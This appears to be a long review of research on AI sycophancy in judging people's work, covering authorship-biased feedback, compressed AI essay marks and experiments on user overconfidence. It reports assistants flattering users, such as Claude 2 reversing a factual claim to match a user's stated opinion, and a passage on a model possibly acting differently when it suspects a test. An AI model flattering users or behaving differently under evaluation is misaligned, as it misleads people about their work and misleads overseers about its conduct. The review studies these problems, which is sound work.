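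An assistant can also judge work more harshly when the user claims to dislike it. One of the arguments was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight is a mixture of all colours. When the user claimed to like it, Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, called it "a strong scientific argument" and accepted the premise about sunlight. When the user claimed to dislike it, Claude 2 replied that the argument "rests on a flawed premise" and denied that sunlight is a true mixture of colours.

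Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4. They ran it without special instructions as a baseline, then with three different system prompts. The objective prompt told the model to aim for accuracy rather than agreement, point out flaws even if not asked, and skip unnecessary praise. The soft prompt told it to be affirming and raise concerns gently, and the hard prompt told it never to contradict the user. GPT-4o judged each pair of comments twice, in both orders, because models can favour whichever text comes first. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the user's remark made the feedback more positive.

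| Version of the model | "I wrote" | "I did not write" | "I really like" | "I really dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.5% | 45.6% | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Objective prompt | 64.4% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 7.1% |
| Soft prompt | 81.1% | 39.1% | 91.6% | 0.8% |
| Hard prompt | 80.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% | 1.1% |

With no special instructions, the model gave a text more positive feedback in 79.5% of comparisons when the user claimed to have written it. This is the usual situation, since nearly everyone who asks for feedback on a draft mentions that it is theirs. For work that users said they liked or had written, the model was about as biased without instructions to flatter as with them.

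The objective prompt reduced the bias, but much of it remained. Measured as a distance from 50%, the effect of "I really like" fell by about two thirds, from 44.7 points to 15.2, and the effect of "I wrote" fell by about half, from 29.5 to 14.4. The effect of "I really dislike" fell only slightly, from 47.8 to 42.9. These percentages exclude comparisons that GPT-4o judged to be ties, so if the objective prompt produced more ties, it reduced the bias by more than the table shows.

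A writer who tells the assistant to be honest still gets feedback that leans toward her own opinion of the work. A confident writer who says she loves her draft gets warmer feedback than an anxious writer who says she hates hers, even if the drafts are equally good. If each treats the reply as an independent opinion, she will become surer of a view the assistant got from her. Presenting the draft as somebody else's looks like the better precaution, because "I did not write" gave results fairly close to 50% with the baseline assistant. Pretending to dislike the draft would replace undeserved praise with undeserved criticism.

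Tact could explain part of the effect. A tactful editor words her comments more gently when the author is in the room, but she lists the same faults. The judge only chose which comment was more positive, so the test doesn't distinguish softer wording from a different verdict, and it counts a slight difference as much as a large one. Claude 2's reversal about sunlight clearly went beyond tact, but the percentages don't show how common such reversals are.

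The test also misses an assistant that flatters everybody equally. If a model calls every poem a masterpiece, the added sentence makes no difference and the result is 50%. The formula from Vennemeyer and colleagues would catch that model, but if the praise stayed within the warranted amount, it would miss a small increase for authorship, which the older test is designed to find. An assistant would have to do well on both measures for its praise to be a reliable guide to quality, and GPT-5.4 and its smaller version did not.

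Techniques that reduce other kinds of sycophancy may not reduce this one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on feedback about the same three kinds of text. The paper's remedy, which disables selected parts of the network, left the average score for positive feedback almost unchanged, at 49.9 compared with 49.4. Two prompts against sycophancy lowered it to 25.3 and 34.9. The scoring may differ from that of Naveed and Fain, so the levels are not comparable, but simple instructions had a real effect in both studies.

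### Code, business plans and research ideas

People often ask assistants about their code, business plans and research ideas, but no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much assistants overpraise such work. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly complain that researchers have rarely measured praise directly.

Praise for business ideas is difficult to check because V, the quality of the contribution, may have no single value. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected about 3,000 scores from experts on 300 product ideas based on patents. The experts rated qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size, and they disagreed substantially. If one competent judge gives an idea 8 and another gives it 4, an assistant that calls the idea promising has flattered the person who proposed it only by the second judge's standard.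 Teachers' marks at least provide an accepted standard for student essays. For code, a researcher could measure excess praise fairly easily with tests that the program either passes or fails, although passing tests is only part of what makes code good.

An assistant may also overpraise a plan because it has missed a flaw. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) describes a polished business pitch that conflicted with China's 2021 ban on for-profit school tutoring. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, with compliments on its formatting and professional tone. When the researchers had the models recall relevant knowledge first, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and a GPT model gave 3.7. Gemini still gave 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning the policy into a competitive advantage.

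This is one example, and the models were grading a document rather than replying to its author. But it shows that an assistant with no tendency to flatter could still tell someone that a doomed plan is excellent. The test by Sharma and colleagues would not detect the problem, because a model that fails to recall the ban will praise the pitch whoever wrote it. Instructing the model to be honest would not help much either, because it would have found no flaw to report.

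### The scores that developers publish

Developers test for sycophancy themselves and report some of the results in their system cards. OpenAI's 2025 figures for GPT-5 are still among the most specific. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 4 for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering and 5.2 for the fast version, so the extra reasoning appears to have reduced sycophancy slightly. Sycophancy is less prominent in later documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety findings, on matters such as hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and misaligned behaviour, but none of them concerns flattery.

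Anthropic has used two methods to test for sycophancy, both listed in the contents of its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. One is a fixed set of prompts, and the other is an automated audit in which another model probes the one under test. An online fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), records Anthropic's claim that its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, the model that Vennemeyer and colleagues had tested. It also reported a slight rise in what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

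That rise matters for self-assessment because someone who hears that their good draft is mediocre has also been misinformed, and may abandon it. A score that counts only flattery would improve if an assistant went from too generous to too negative, and would not count this harm.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures measure praise for people's work separately from other sycophancy. The two companies also use different tests, so their results cannot be compared. The figures do suggest that both companies have reduced sycophancy in general, so excess praise has probably fallen too.

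Models may also behave differently with real users than they do in tests. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked a belief that it was being tested to some choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model is more candid when it suspects a test, its published score will understate how much it flatters people who show it their work.

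## AI marks and comments on student writing

Student essays are a good test of an AI assistant's judgement because examiners already mark them, which lets researchers compare the assistant's opinion with an official one. According to *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), 88% of British undergraduates surveyed in 2025 had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, and students routinely ask it to criticise drafts and estimate their quality. If an assistant gives an essay 56 when an examiner would give it 45, the student may hand it in and miss a chance to improve it.

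### How three models marked 761 assignments

Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments that students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham had submitted for their degrees. University staff had already marked them all. British universities mark out of 100, and a mark of 70 or more is excellent and counts as a First. The 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third. Anything below 40 is a fail.

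In March 2026 the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark every assignment. They told each model that it was an experienced examiner at the university and did not present the essay as the user's own, so the marks show how well the models judge writing when there is no author to flatter.

The researchers first tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments. The versions differed in how much of the marking criteria they included, whether they included how many assignments usually fall into each class, and whether they asked for a mark immediately or after structured reasoning. The researchers then used the most accurate version for each model on the other 608 assignments. A student who just pastes in an essay would probably get a less accurate mark, partly because she is unlikely to mention the usual spread of grades. Including that information made Claude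 and Gemini about half a mark more accurate. Surprisingly, including the full marking criteria helped none of the models and made Gemini less accurate.

The table compares the examiners' marks with an average of the three models' marks. The rank correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks agree on the order of the assignments.

| University | Assignments | Rank correlation | Same degree class | Average gap in marks |
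|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.68 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.48 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.39 | 35% | 8.3 |

The University of Cambridge's announcement of the project's results, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), reports that AI marks matched examiners' degree classes around half the time. That is roughly the average of the three universities' rates. The rate over all 608 assignments was only 44%, because most of them came from Manchester, where the rate was lower.

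Examiners also disagree with one another. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and was lower on optional ones. In another study, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, which correlated at between 0.47 and 0.72. By this standard, the models ranked the Cambridge assignments about as well as a second examiner might, barely met the standard at Nottingham, and fell short at Manchester. The comparison is loose because each assignment in the new study had only one final mark, so nobody knows how closely a second examiner would have matched it.

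The wider spread of grades at Manchester explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester and Cambridge, and the study could not explain the rest. A student therefore can't assume that a model will judge her essay accurately just because it did so for essays at another university.

### Too high for weak work, too low for strong work

On average the models were slightly harsh. Their combined marks were 2.5 below the examiners'. But the error depended heavily on how good the assignment was:

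| Examiner's mark | Average error of the machine marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

All three models showed this pattern at all three universities. Corsi and colleagues call it compression, because the marks bunch together in the middle of the scale. When the examiners' marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only about 2.5 to 3.

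The published averages make it possible to work out what would typically happen to one weak essay and one strong one. The examiners' average mark was about 63.4, the models' combined average was 60.9, and each extra mark from an examiner went with an extra 0.27 from the models. The expected machine mark is therefore

60.9 + 0.27 × (examiner's mark − 63.4).

An essay that an examiner marks at 45 is likely to get about 56 from the models, and one that an examiner marks at 75 is likely to get about 64, so a 30-mark gap shrinks to about 8.

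A uniformly lenient marker who added 10 to every mark would give the two essays 55 and 85. Both students would hear good news, the gap between them would still be 30, and anyone who knew about the leniency could subtract 10 to recover the right marks. No single correction works for compressed marks, because the weak essay needs 11 marks taken off and the strong one needs 11 added. Corsi and colleagues improved Claude's average accuracy by adding 3.9 to all its marks, but this raises the already inflated mark of a weak essay.

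An AI that marks towards the middle misleads both weak and strong students, but it flatters only the weak ones. It gives a lower second to a weak student whose essay deserves a Third, five marks above a fail. She then has less reason to revise, ask her tutor for help or choose a different topic. It gives an upper second to a strong student whose essay deserves a First, and he may spend a week repairing work that was already excellent.

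Some of this pattern would appear even if the second marker were human. An essay can get 45 because it is poor or because the examiner marked it too harshly, and a second examiner would tend to give the harshly marked essays more. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.7 and are equally spread out, the essays that one marks at 45 will average between 50 and 51 from the other. So perhaps half of the 11-mark error on the weakest work reflects harsh marking by the examiners. But a second examiner's marks would be as widely spread as the first's, whereas the standard deviation of the models' marks was between 46% and 83% of the examiners', depending on the model and the university.

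Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Grading the Graders*, found the same pattern with a method that depends less on the examiner being right. Eight instructors and two versions of ChatGPT marked 186 essays from an introductory psychology course at the US Military Academy. The researchers grouped the essays by the average of the instructor's mark and ChatGPT's, so that an error in the instructor's mark would not alone decide an essay's group. GPT-4o's marks were about 4 points higher than the instructors' in the lowest quarter and nearly 5 points lower in the highest. These errors are smaller than those in the British study. GPT-4o's average mark was similar to the instructors', so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the errors.

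Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays to find out whether students could use ChatGPT to judge their own work. According to their statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that an examiner marked at 50 and about 67 to one that an examiner marked at 80, so a student could learn almost nothing from the mark. Only one examiner marked each essay, so some of the discrepancy probably comes from the examiner, but Kay and colleagues advise students not to rely on these models to judge their performance.

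Kay and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1's marks depended on how it was given the essays. When it had only the essay and the marking criteria, its marks averaged 3.6 below the examiners'. When it marked the essays one after another in a single chat, again with only the criteria, its marks averaged 7.3 above the examiners'. The researchers could not explain the difference, but it suggests that a student who submits several drafts in the same chat should be wary of a rising mark.

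Compression can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. A marker who can only partly tell good essays from bad ones will make smaller errors on average by staying near the middle. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the combined machine marks to match the spread of the examiners' marks, the average error grew by more than a mark, because stretching also magnified the models' mistakes about individual essays. A student who has only a machine mark of 56 to go on is not, on average, being flattered. A rough calculation from the published correlation and slope suggests that examiners gave the assignments the models marked at 56 an average of about 59. But an essay marked at 56 could be worth 45 or 70, and if it is worth 45, the student would get little warning. The models' main weakness as markers is that they distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker essays, while their bias is small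 and slightly negative.

Marks may be more reliable for other kinds of work. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how well models mark structured physics questions, essays and scientific plots. They concluded that the validity of a model's marks depends on how well explicit criteria fit the task. This is consistent with the finding that assistants overpraise moral arguments far more often than chemistry answers.

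### Why a second opinion from another model does not help

Universities often have two people mark the same work, because one may be too harsh and the other too kind. Averaging their marks then cancels some of the error. If three examiners give 39, 44 and 52 to an essay worth 45, the average is exactly right. But if three AI models give the same essay 55, 56 and 57, all their errors are in the same direction, and the average is 11 marks too high.

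Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the models' marks. Their main method, an average weighted by each model's past accuracy, was not clearly better than the best single model at any university. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with about 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Even among assignments that the examiner had given the same mark, the models tended to favour the same ones. The study could not rule out that some of this agreement arose because the models were right and the examiner was wrong.

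A student who checks ChatGPT's opinion with Claude may take their agreement as confirmation when both have made the same mistake. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester, where they agreed least with the examiners. Asking the same model again is not a better check. When the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, Claude and Gemini gave almost identical marks each time, and GPT-5.4's marks typically varied by less than a point.

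One version of the prompt included a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle and an instruction to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. This made no model more accurate, and it made Claude slightly worse. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. It averaged 60 out of 100 for Claude, 77 for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Gemini, and for each model it varied little from one assignment to the next. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were slightly more confident when their errors were larger.

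The models also gave more weight than examiners to surface features of the writing. The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and number of spelling mistakes. These features and the university together accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the examiners' marks. Averaging several models exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the figure for each model alone was at least 32%. Assignments with more complex sentences got higher marks from the models but not from the examiners. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a student who revises until the machine mark goes up could make the sentences more elaborate without improving the essay.

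### What the comments praise and correct

Students usually get comments as well as a mark, and comments can mislead in other ways. ChatGPT's comments on the essays from the US Military Academy averaged 455 words, and words with a positive tone outnumbered negative ones by about 20 to 1. This ratio doesn't show how much ChatGPT praised the essays, because polite advice on how to fix a bad paragraph may also contain many positive words. The researchers counted these words only in ChatGPT's comments, so there is no ratio for the instructors' comments to compare it with.

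Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared models' comments on student writing with teachers' comments. They collected 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers had attached to passages in 448 school essays, and asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write the same kind of comments. The table shows how common some types of comment were. One comment can count under several types.

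| Type of comment | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Asks for more detail or text | 18% | 28% |
| Corrects the student's wording directly | 25% | 56% |
| Gives a command | 47% | 73% |

These comments are not flattery. Teachers were more likely than the model to add something personal, such as "I love that you stay in contact with the library." The instructions probably made a difference, because they told the model to act as a teacher and write comments that would help a student revise. A student who asks an assistant what it thinks of her essay is asking for a judgment, and the earlier tests of praise in conversation are a better guide to how it will respond.

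Most of the models' comments told the student exactly what to change, but a list of corrections doesn't tell her how good the essay is. She could fix every comma and still have an essay with no argument, and having dealt with every comment, she may well think it is finished. The models also asked fewer questions than the teachers and less often invited students to evaluate their own writing, with a question such as "Is this the right tone for your audience?" Unlike a ready-made correction, such a question makes the student practise judging her own work.

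*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared comments from small open models with published human comments on practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It reports that the models' comments focused more on an essay's strengths, while the human comments were better at pointing out its weaknesses. The paper's figures only partly support this. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the comments from Google's Gemma 3 12B to the human ones for highlighting strengths on 67% of essays, and for highlighting weaknesses on 58%. With the team's own system, in which several copies of the model each assess one aspect of the essay, the figures were 53% for strengths and 80% for weaknesses.

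Models' ratings of model-written comments are also questionable. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), students explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants gave feedback on 90 of the answers. Human experts rated o1's feedback higher on average, although the best feedback often came from one of the teaching assistants. When a model did the rating, it scored its own feedback higher than the experts had. One of the five criteria was whether the feedback acknowledged what the student had got right, so deserved praise counted toward the rating.

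Chen and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of AI and human feedback. In 2024, Steiss and colleagues found that trained educators gave somewhat better feedback than GPT-3.5 on 200 school essays. The educators' feedback was more accurate, better at picking out the most important problems and more supportive in tone. Dai and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 and the instructor praised and criticized the same points in 103 student project proposals. The two agreed well on whether the topic was suitable but poorly on other qualities, such as novelty and clarity. This level of agreement is closer to what a student wants to know than the number of compliments, because it shows whether the praise is for the right things. Both studies used models that are now old.

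Longer feedback is not necessarily more informative. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the project behind the study of 761 assignments, found that examiners typically wrote 100 to 200 words, while the models wrote three to eight times as many. When the project's focus groups saw human and AI comments of the same length, they found it hard to tell which was which. Students therefore can't count on being able to tell from a comment's wording that it came from an AI model that gives nearly all work a middling mark.

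In *Marking the Markers*, Brookes reports more favourable results from ten creative writing essays. Given some marked examples, GPT-5 was 5.6 times as consistent as three human markers, and its feedback was rated 61% more actionable. Ten essays is a very small sample, and consistent marks can still be inaccurate, as they would be if a marker gave every essay 60.

### Revision, later writing and self-knowledge

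AI feedback could help a student improve her current draft, write better next time without help, or judge her own level more accurately. Success at one is not evidence of success at the others.

There is some good evidence that AI feedback helps students revise. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Some students got feedback that the assistants wrote alone, and others got feedback that the assistants wrote with AI suggestions, which they could accept, edit or reject. The second group produced better revisions. But the teaching assistants could remove undeserved praise before students saw it, and students who consult a chatbot on their own don't have that check.

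Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Meyer and colleagues in which the feedback went straight to the students. The trial involved 459 pupils learning English. One group revised an essay with comments from GPT-3.5, while the other got only a general instruction to revise. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect.

The pupils then wrote an essay on a new topic. Those who had received AI comments did 0.13 standard deviations better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they had rated the comments 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the other group had rated the general instruction, and they felt more motivated. Their enthusiasm was a poor guide to how much they had learned, though it is not surprising that they preferred real comments to none.

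Other trials in the same review also found limited lasting benefits. Kinder and colleagues (2025) gave 269 trainee teachers either GPT-4's comments on their own answers or a standard explanation by an expert. On a new case, those who had received GPT-4's comments justified their decisions slightly better but did not make better decisions. Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave programming students AI explanations of their errors, but almost all the benefits disappeared once the students no longer had the explanations. Although this trial involved programming rather than essay writing, it shows how a student could mistake the quality of assisted work for her own ability.

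The evidence on whether students come to judge their own level better is much thinner. Chen and colleagues report results from these trials on performance, persistence, feelings and the usefulness of the feedback, but not on students' estimates of how good their own work was. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, followed 283 Estonian students who repeatedly got AI feedback on essays and wrote down what they thought of it. The students found it helpful more often than not. About a tenth thought it unhelpful, and this became more common towards the end of the semester. They may have become better at spotting weak advice or grown tired of the exercise. In either case they were assessing the feedback rather than their own work, and a student can find a comment helpful and still overestimate the grade her essay deserves.

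The effect of a compressed mark on a student's self-assessment would depend on what she believed beforehand. Suppose her essay is worth 45 and the model gives it 56. The mark should bring her closer to the truth if she had expected 65, but take her further away if she had expected 50. A trial would also have to report results for weak and strong students separately. If students moved their estimates towards the machine marks, weak students' estimates could rise while strong students' fell, and the average might not change.

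## Experiments on confidence after talking with an agreeable chatbot

The marking studies do not show whether students would believe an AI model's marks. Several experiments have measured what people believe after talking with a chatbot, such as how they rate their own intelligence, how sure they are of a guess, and how many test questions they think they got right. Most of these experiments also varied how agreeable the chatbot was. None asked people to rate a piece of their own work, such as an essay or a business plan, and compared that rating with an expert's.

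### Political conversations and self-ratings

The largest of these studies, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), had 3,285 participants in three experiments. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, one with a chatbot instructed to question them, and one with a baseline assistant with no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

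Agreeable chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. The paper's abstract gives no figure for the increase and reports no corresponding decrease after conversations with a disagreeable chatbot. The effects on political attitudes were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

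Discussing gun control for a few minutes doesn't make people more intelligent, so the higher ratings add to their existing tendency to overrate themselves. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so using AI can't by itself explain a difference from that group. But participants rated themselves rather than anything they had made. Someone who feels cleverer than usual might also think better of a story she wrote, though the experiments did not test this.

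People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is worrying because a writer who wrongly thinks an assistant is impartial will give its praise too much weight. But the conversations were political, so people probably took "biased" to mean taking sides. Someone could think a chatbot is fair about immigration and still suspect that it is too kind about her poems.

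The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested which part of the chatbots' agreeable behaviour changed people's minds. Some chatbots backed up their agreement or disagreement with facts, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. Iyer reports that without facts, agreeable and disagreeable chatbots did not differ in their effect on extremity. If feedback on work has similar effects, "this is wonderful" may please a writer without persuading her, while a list of real strengths could change her mind. The abstract does not attribute the rise in self-ratings to either facts or validation.

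These results mostly concern chatbots that the researchers told to be agreeable. In the first experiment, the baseline assistant did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would.

### Guessing a rule about three numbers

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a clearer effect from a baseline assistant. They begin with an exchange in which a user proposes a paper on sycophantic AI and Gemini 3 Pro calls the topic "strong, timely, and high-impact". Their experiment used something much simpler than a research proposal, so they could check people's confidence against a known answer.

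The experiment adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another three numbers, and they guessed and rated again. After one more set of numbers, they gave a final guess and rating. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. A tempting but too narrow guess is "even numbers that go up by two".

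The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its numbers. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. A third chatbot ignored the guess and used a fixed list of random even numbers. The baseline assistant had instructions to run the game but none about which numbers to choose.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
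|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Baseline assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The baseline assistant had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, but very few were right. The confirming assistant raised confidence by 10.5 points even among people who never found the rule.

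The figures also allow a rough estimate of how overconfident people were. Confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and everyone saw 2-4-6 first, so the baseline group probably started at about the same level. If so, it finished at 62 or higher, when only about 6% of its guesses were correct, which is a bias of at least 56 points. Most of this bias existed before the chatbot showed anyone any numbers. The chatbot added about 5 points, whereas random numbers would have removed most of the bias.

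The evidence on finding the rule is weaker than the evidence on confidence. 8.4% of people found the rule with the confirming chatbot and 14.1% with the disconfirming one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large gap between the random numbers and the baseline assistant is convincing, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group). Random numbers may have worked better than deliberately contrary ones because they rule out more wrong answers. A contrary sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but not "increases in equal steps".

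It is also unclear whether the baseline assistant was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths infer that it picked numbers to suit people's guesses, because its results resembled those of the confirming chatbot. But a model that showed 8-10-12 because it is the obvious continuation, regardless of the guesses, would have produced similar results. They suggest several possible causes of the assistant's behavior, including the model treating a request for help as a request for supporting examples.

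A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent and correct. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery was not obviously more harmful than the baseline assistant's choice of numbers. The researchers took this approach from Rathje and colleagues, whose agreeable chatbots may therefore have complimented people's intelligence as well as their political views. If so, the higher self-ratings in the political experiments could be a response to praise as well as agreement.

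### How true examples can mislead

The numbers that raised people's confidence were valid examples of the true rule. Batista and Griffiths explain mathematically how true examples can mislead even someone who reasons well.

In this example with invented figures, only two rules are possible. The narrow rule allows 10 sets of numbers. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows those 10 and 90 others. Someone thinks the two rules are equally likely and guesses the narrow one. An honest chatbot gives an example picked at random from the 100 sets that follow the true rule. Nine times out of ten, the example breaks the narrow rule, and the person immediately drops the guess.

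A sycophantic chatbot picks from the 10 sets that fit the person's guess, but the person assumes it picks at random from all the sets the true rule allows. If that were so, this example would have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad rule. The odds on the narrow rule therefore rise from 1:1 to 10:1 (91%), and a second such example raises them to 100:1 (99%). The person doesn't have to be vain or stubborn to reach this confidence, and the calculation is correct. Their only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses its examples. Someone who knew that it would choose examples to fit any guess would not have become more confident.

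Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of people learns nothing on average from such a chatbot, provided that they guess each rule in proportion to how likely they think it is. Suppose 100 people are undecided, so 50 guess each rule. The 50 who guess the narrow rule all see an example that fits it and become 91% sure of it. Of the 50 who guess the broad rule, 45 see an example that disproves the narrow rule, and 5 happen to see one that fits both and become 91% sure of the narrow rule. The group's average confidence in the narrow rule is now

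(55 × 91% + 45 × 0%) / 100 ≈ 50%,

exactly where it began. Everybody is much surer than before, but the group is no nearer the truth. An honest chatbot would have lowered the average to 9%.

Feedback on a draft could work in the same way. A writer might say she is pleased with a chapter, and the assistant might respond by listing its real strengths. If she takes the list for a fair sample of what a reader would notice, each item makes her more confident that the chapter is ready. The earlier finding that assistants comment more positively when a user writes "I really like" suggests that they do select strengths in this way. But the experiment used examples of a number rule, and a writer may be more suspicious of an assistant's opinion of her chapter than of three numbers. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the task was abstract and had low stakes.

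### Novices with faulty code

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic task. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. Every student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

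Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misunderstanding and passed it to whichever chatbot was in use. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the misunderstanding, while the less sycophantic one had no such instructions and usually corrected it. The experiment therefore tested agreement rather than praise. In the paper's illustration, the less sycophantic chatbot also says "Great idea" before correcting the student.

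With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all the mistakes would have brought. With the highly sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. Students asked both chatbots about as many misguided questions and followed their advice about as often, but the highly sycophantic chatbot gave bad advice much more often. After the chatbot endorsed a mistaken idea, one student spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to run, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

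Before and after each session, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot reduced their confidence in their wrong beliefs, while the highly sycophantic one left it about the same. Since that confidence did not rise significantly, it would be more accurate to say that the highly sycophantic chatbot failed to correct misconceptions than to say, as Bo and colleagues do, that it reinforced them. That is still harmful, because a student who asks for help and keeps her mistakes has lost a chance to learn. The number of beliefs that students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but how strongly they held the right and wrong ones did.

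The students also rated two statements that come close to self-assessment. Their ratings of the statement that the chatbot had made them more confident in their ideas did not differ significantly between the chatbots. They gave higher ratings to the statement that they had significantly improved the program after using the less sycophantic chatbot, which had in fact helped them more. So they had some idea of which program they had repaired better, probably in part because they could run a function that displayed the program's accuracy and other scores as they worked. A person writing a short story has no such display and would have to rely more on the chatbot's opinion.

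Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots that related to sycophancy. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some students who had got little help from the highly sycophantic chatbot blamed themselves. One thought their uninformed questions had made them do worse, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked for any. An agreeable chatbot could therefore make people think less of their own skill if it lets them fail and they don't realise why.

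Correcting people can make them trust a chatbot less. One student was sure that a model with only six inputs could not be overfitting, or learning accidental details of its data. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, much as people in the political experiments saw disagreeable chatbots as biased. Overall, though, students found the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. With 24 participants, the study could have missed modest differences in these ratings.

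### Overestimation without flattery

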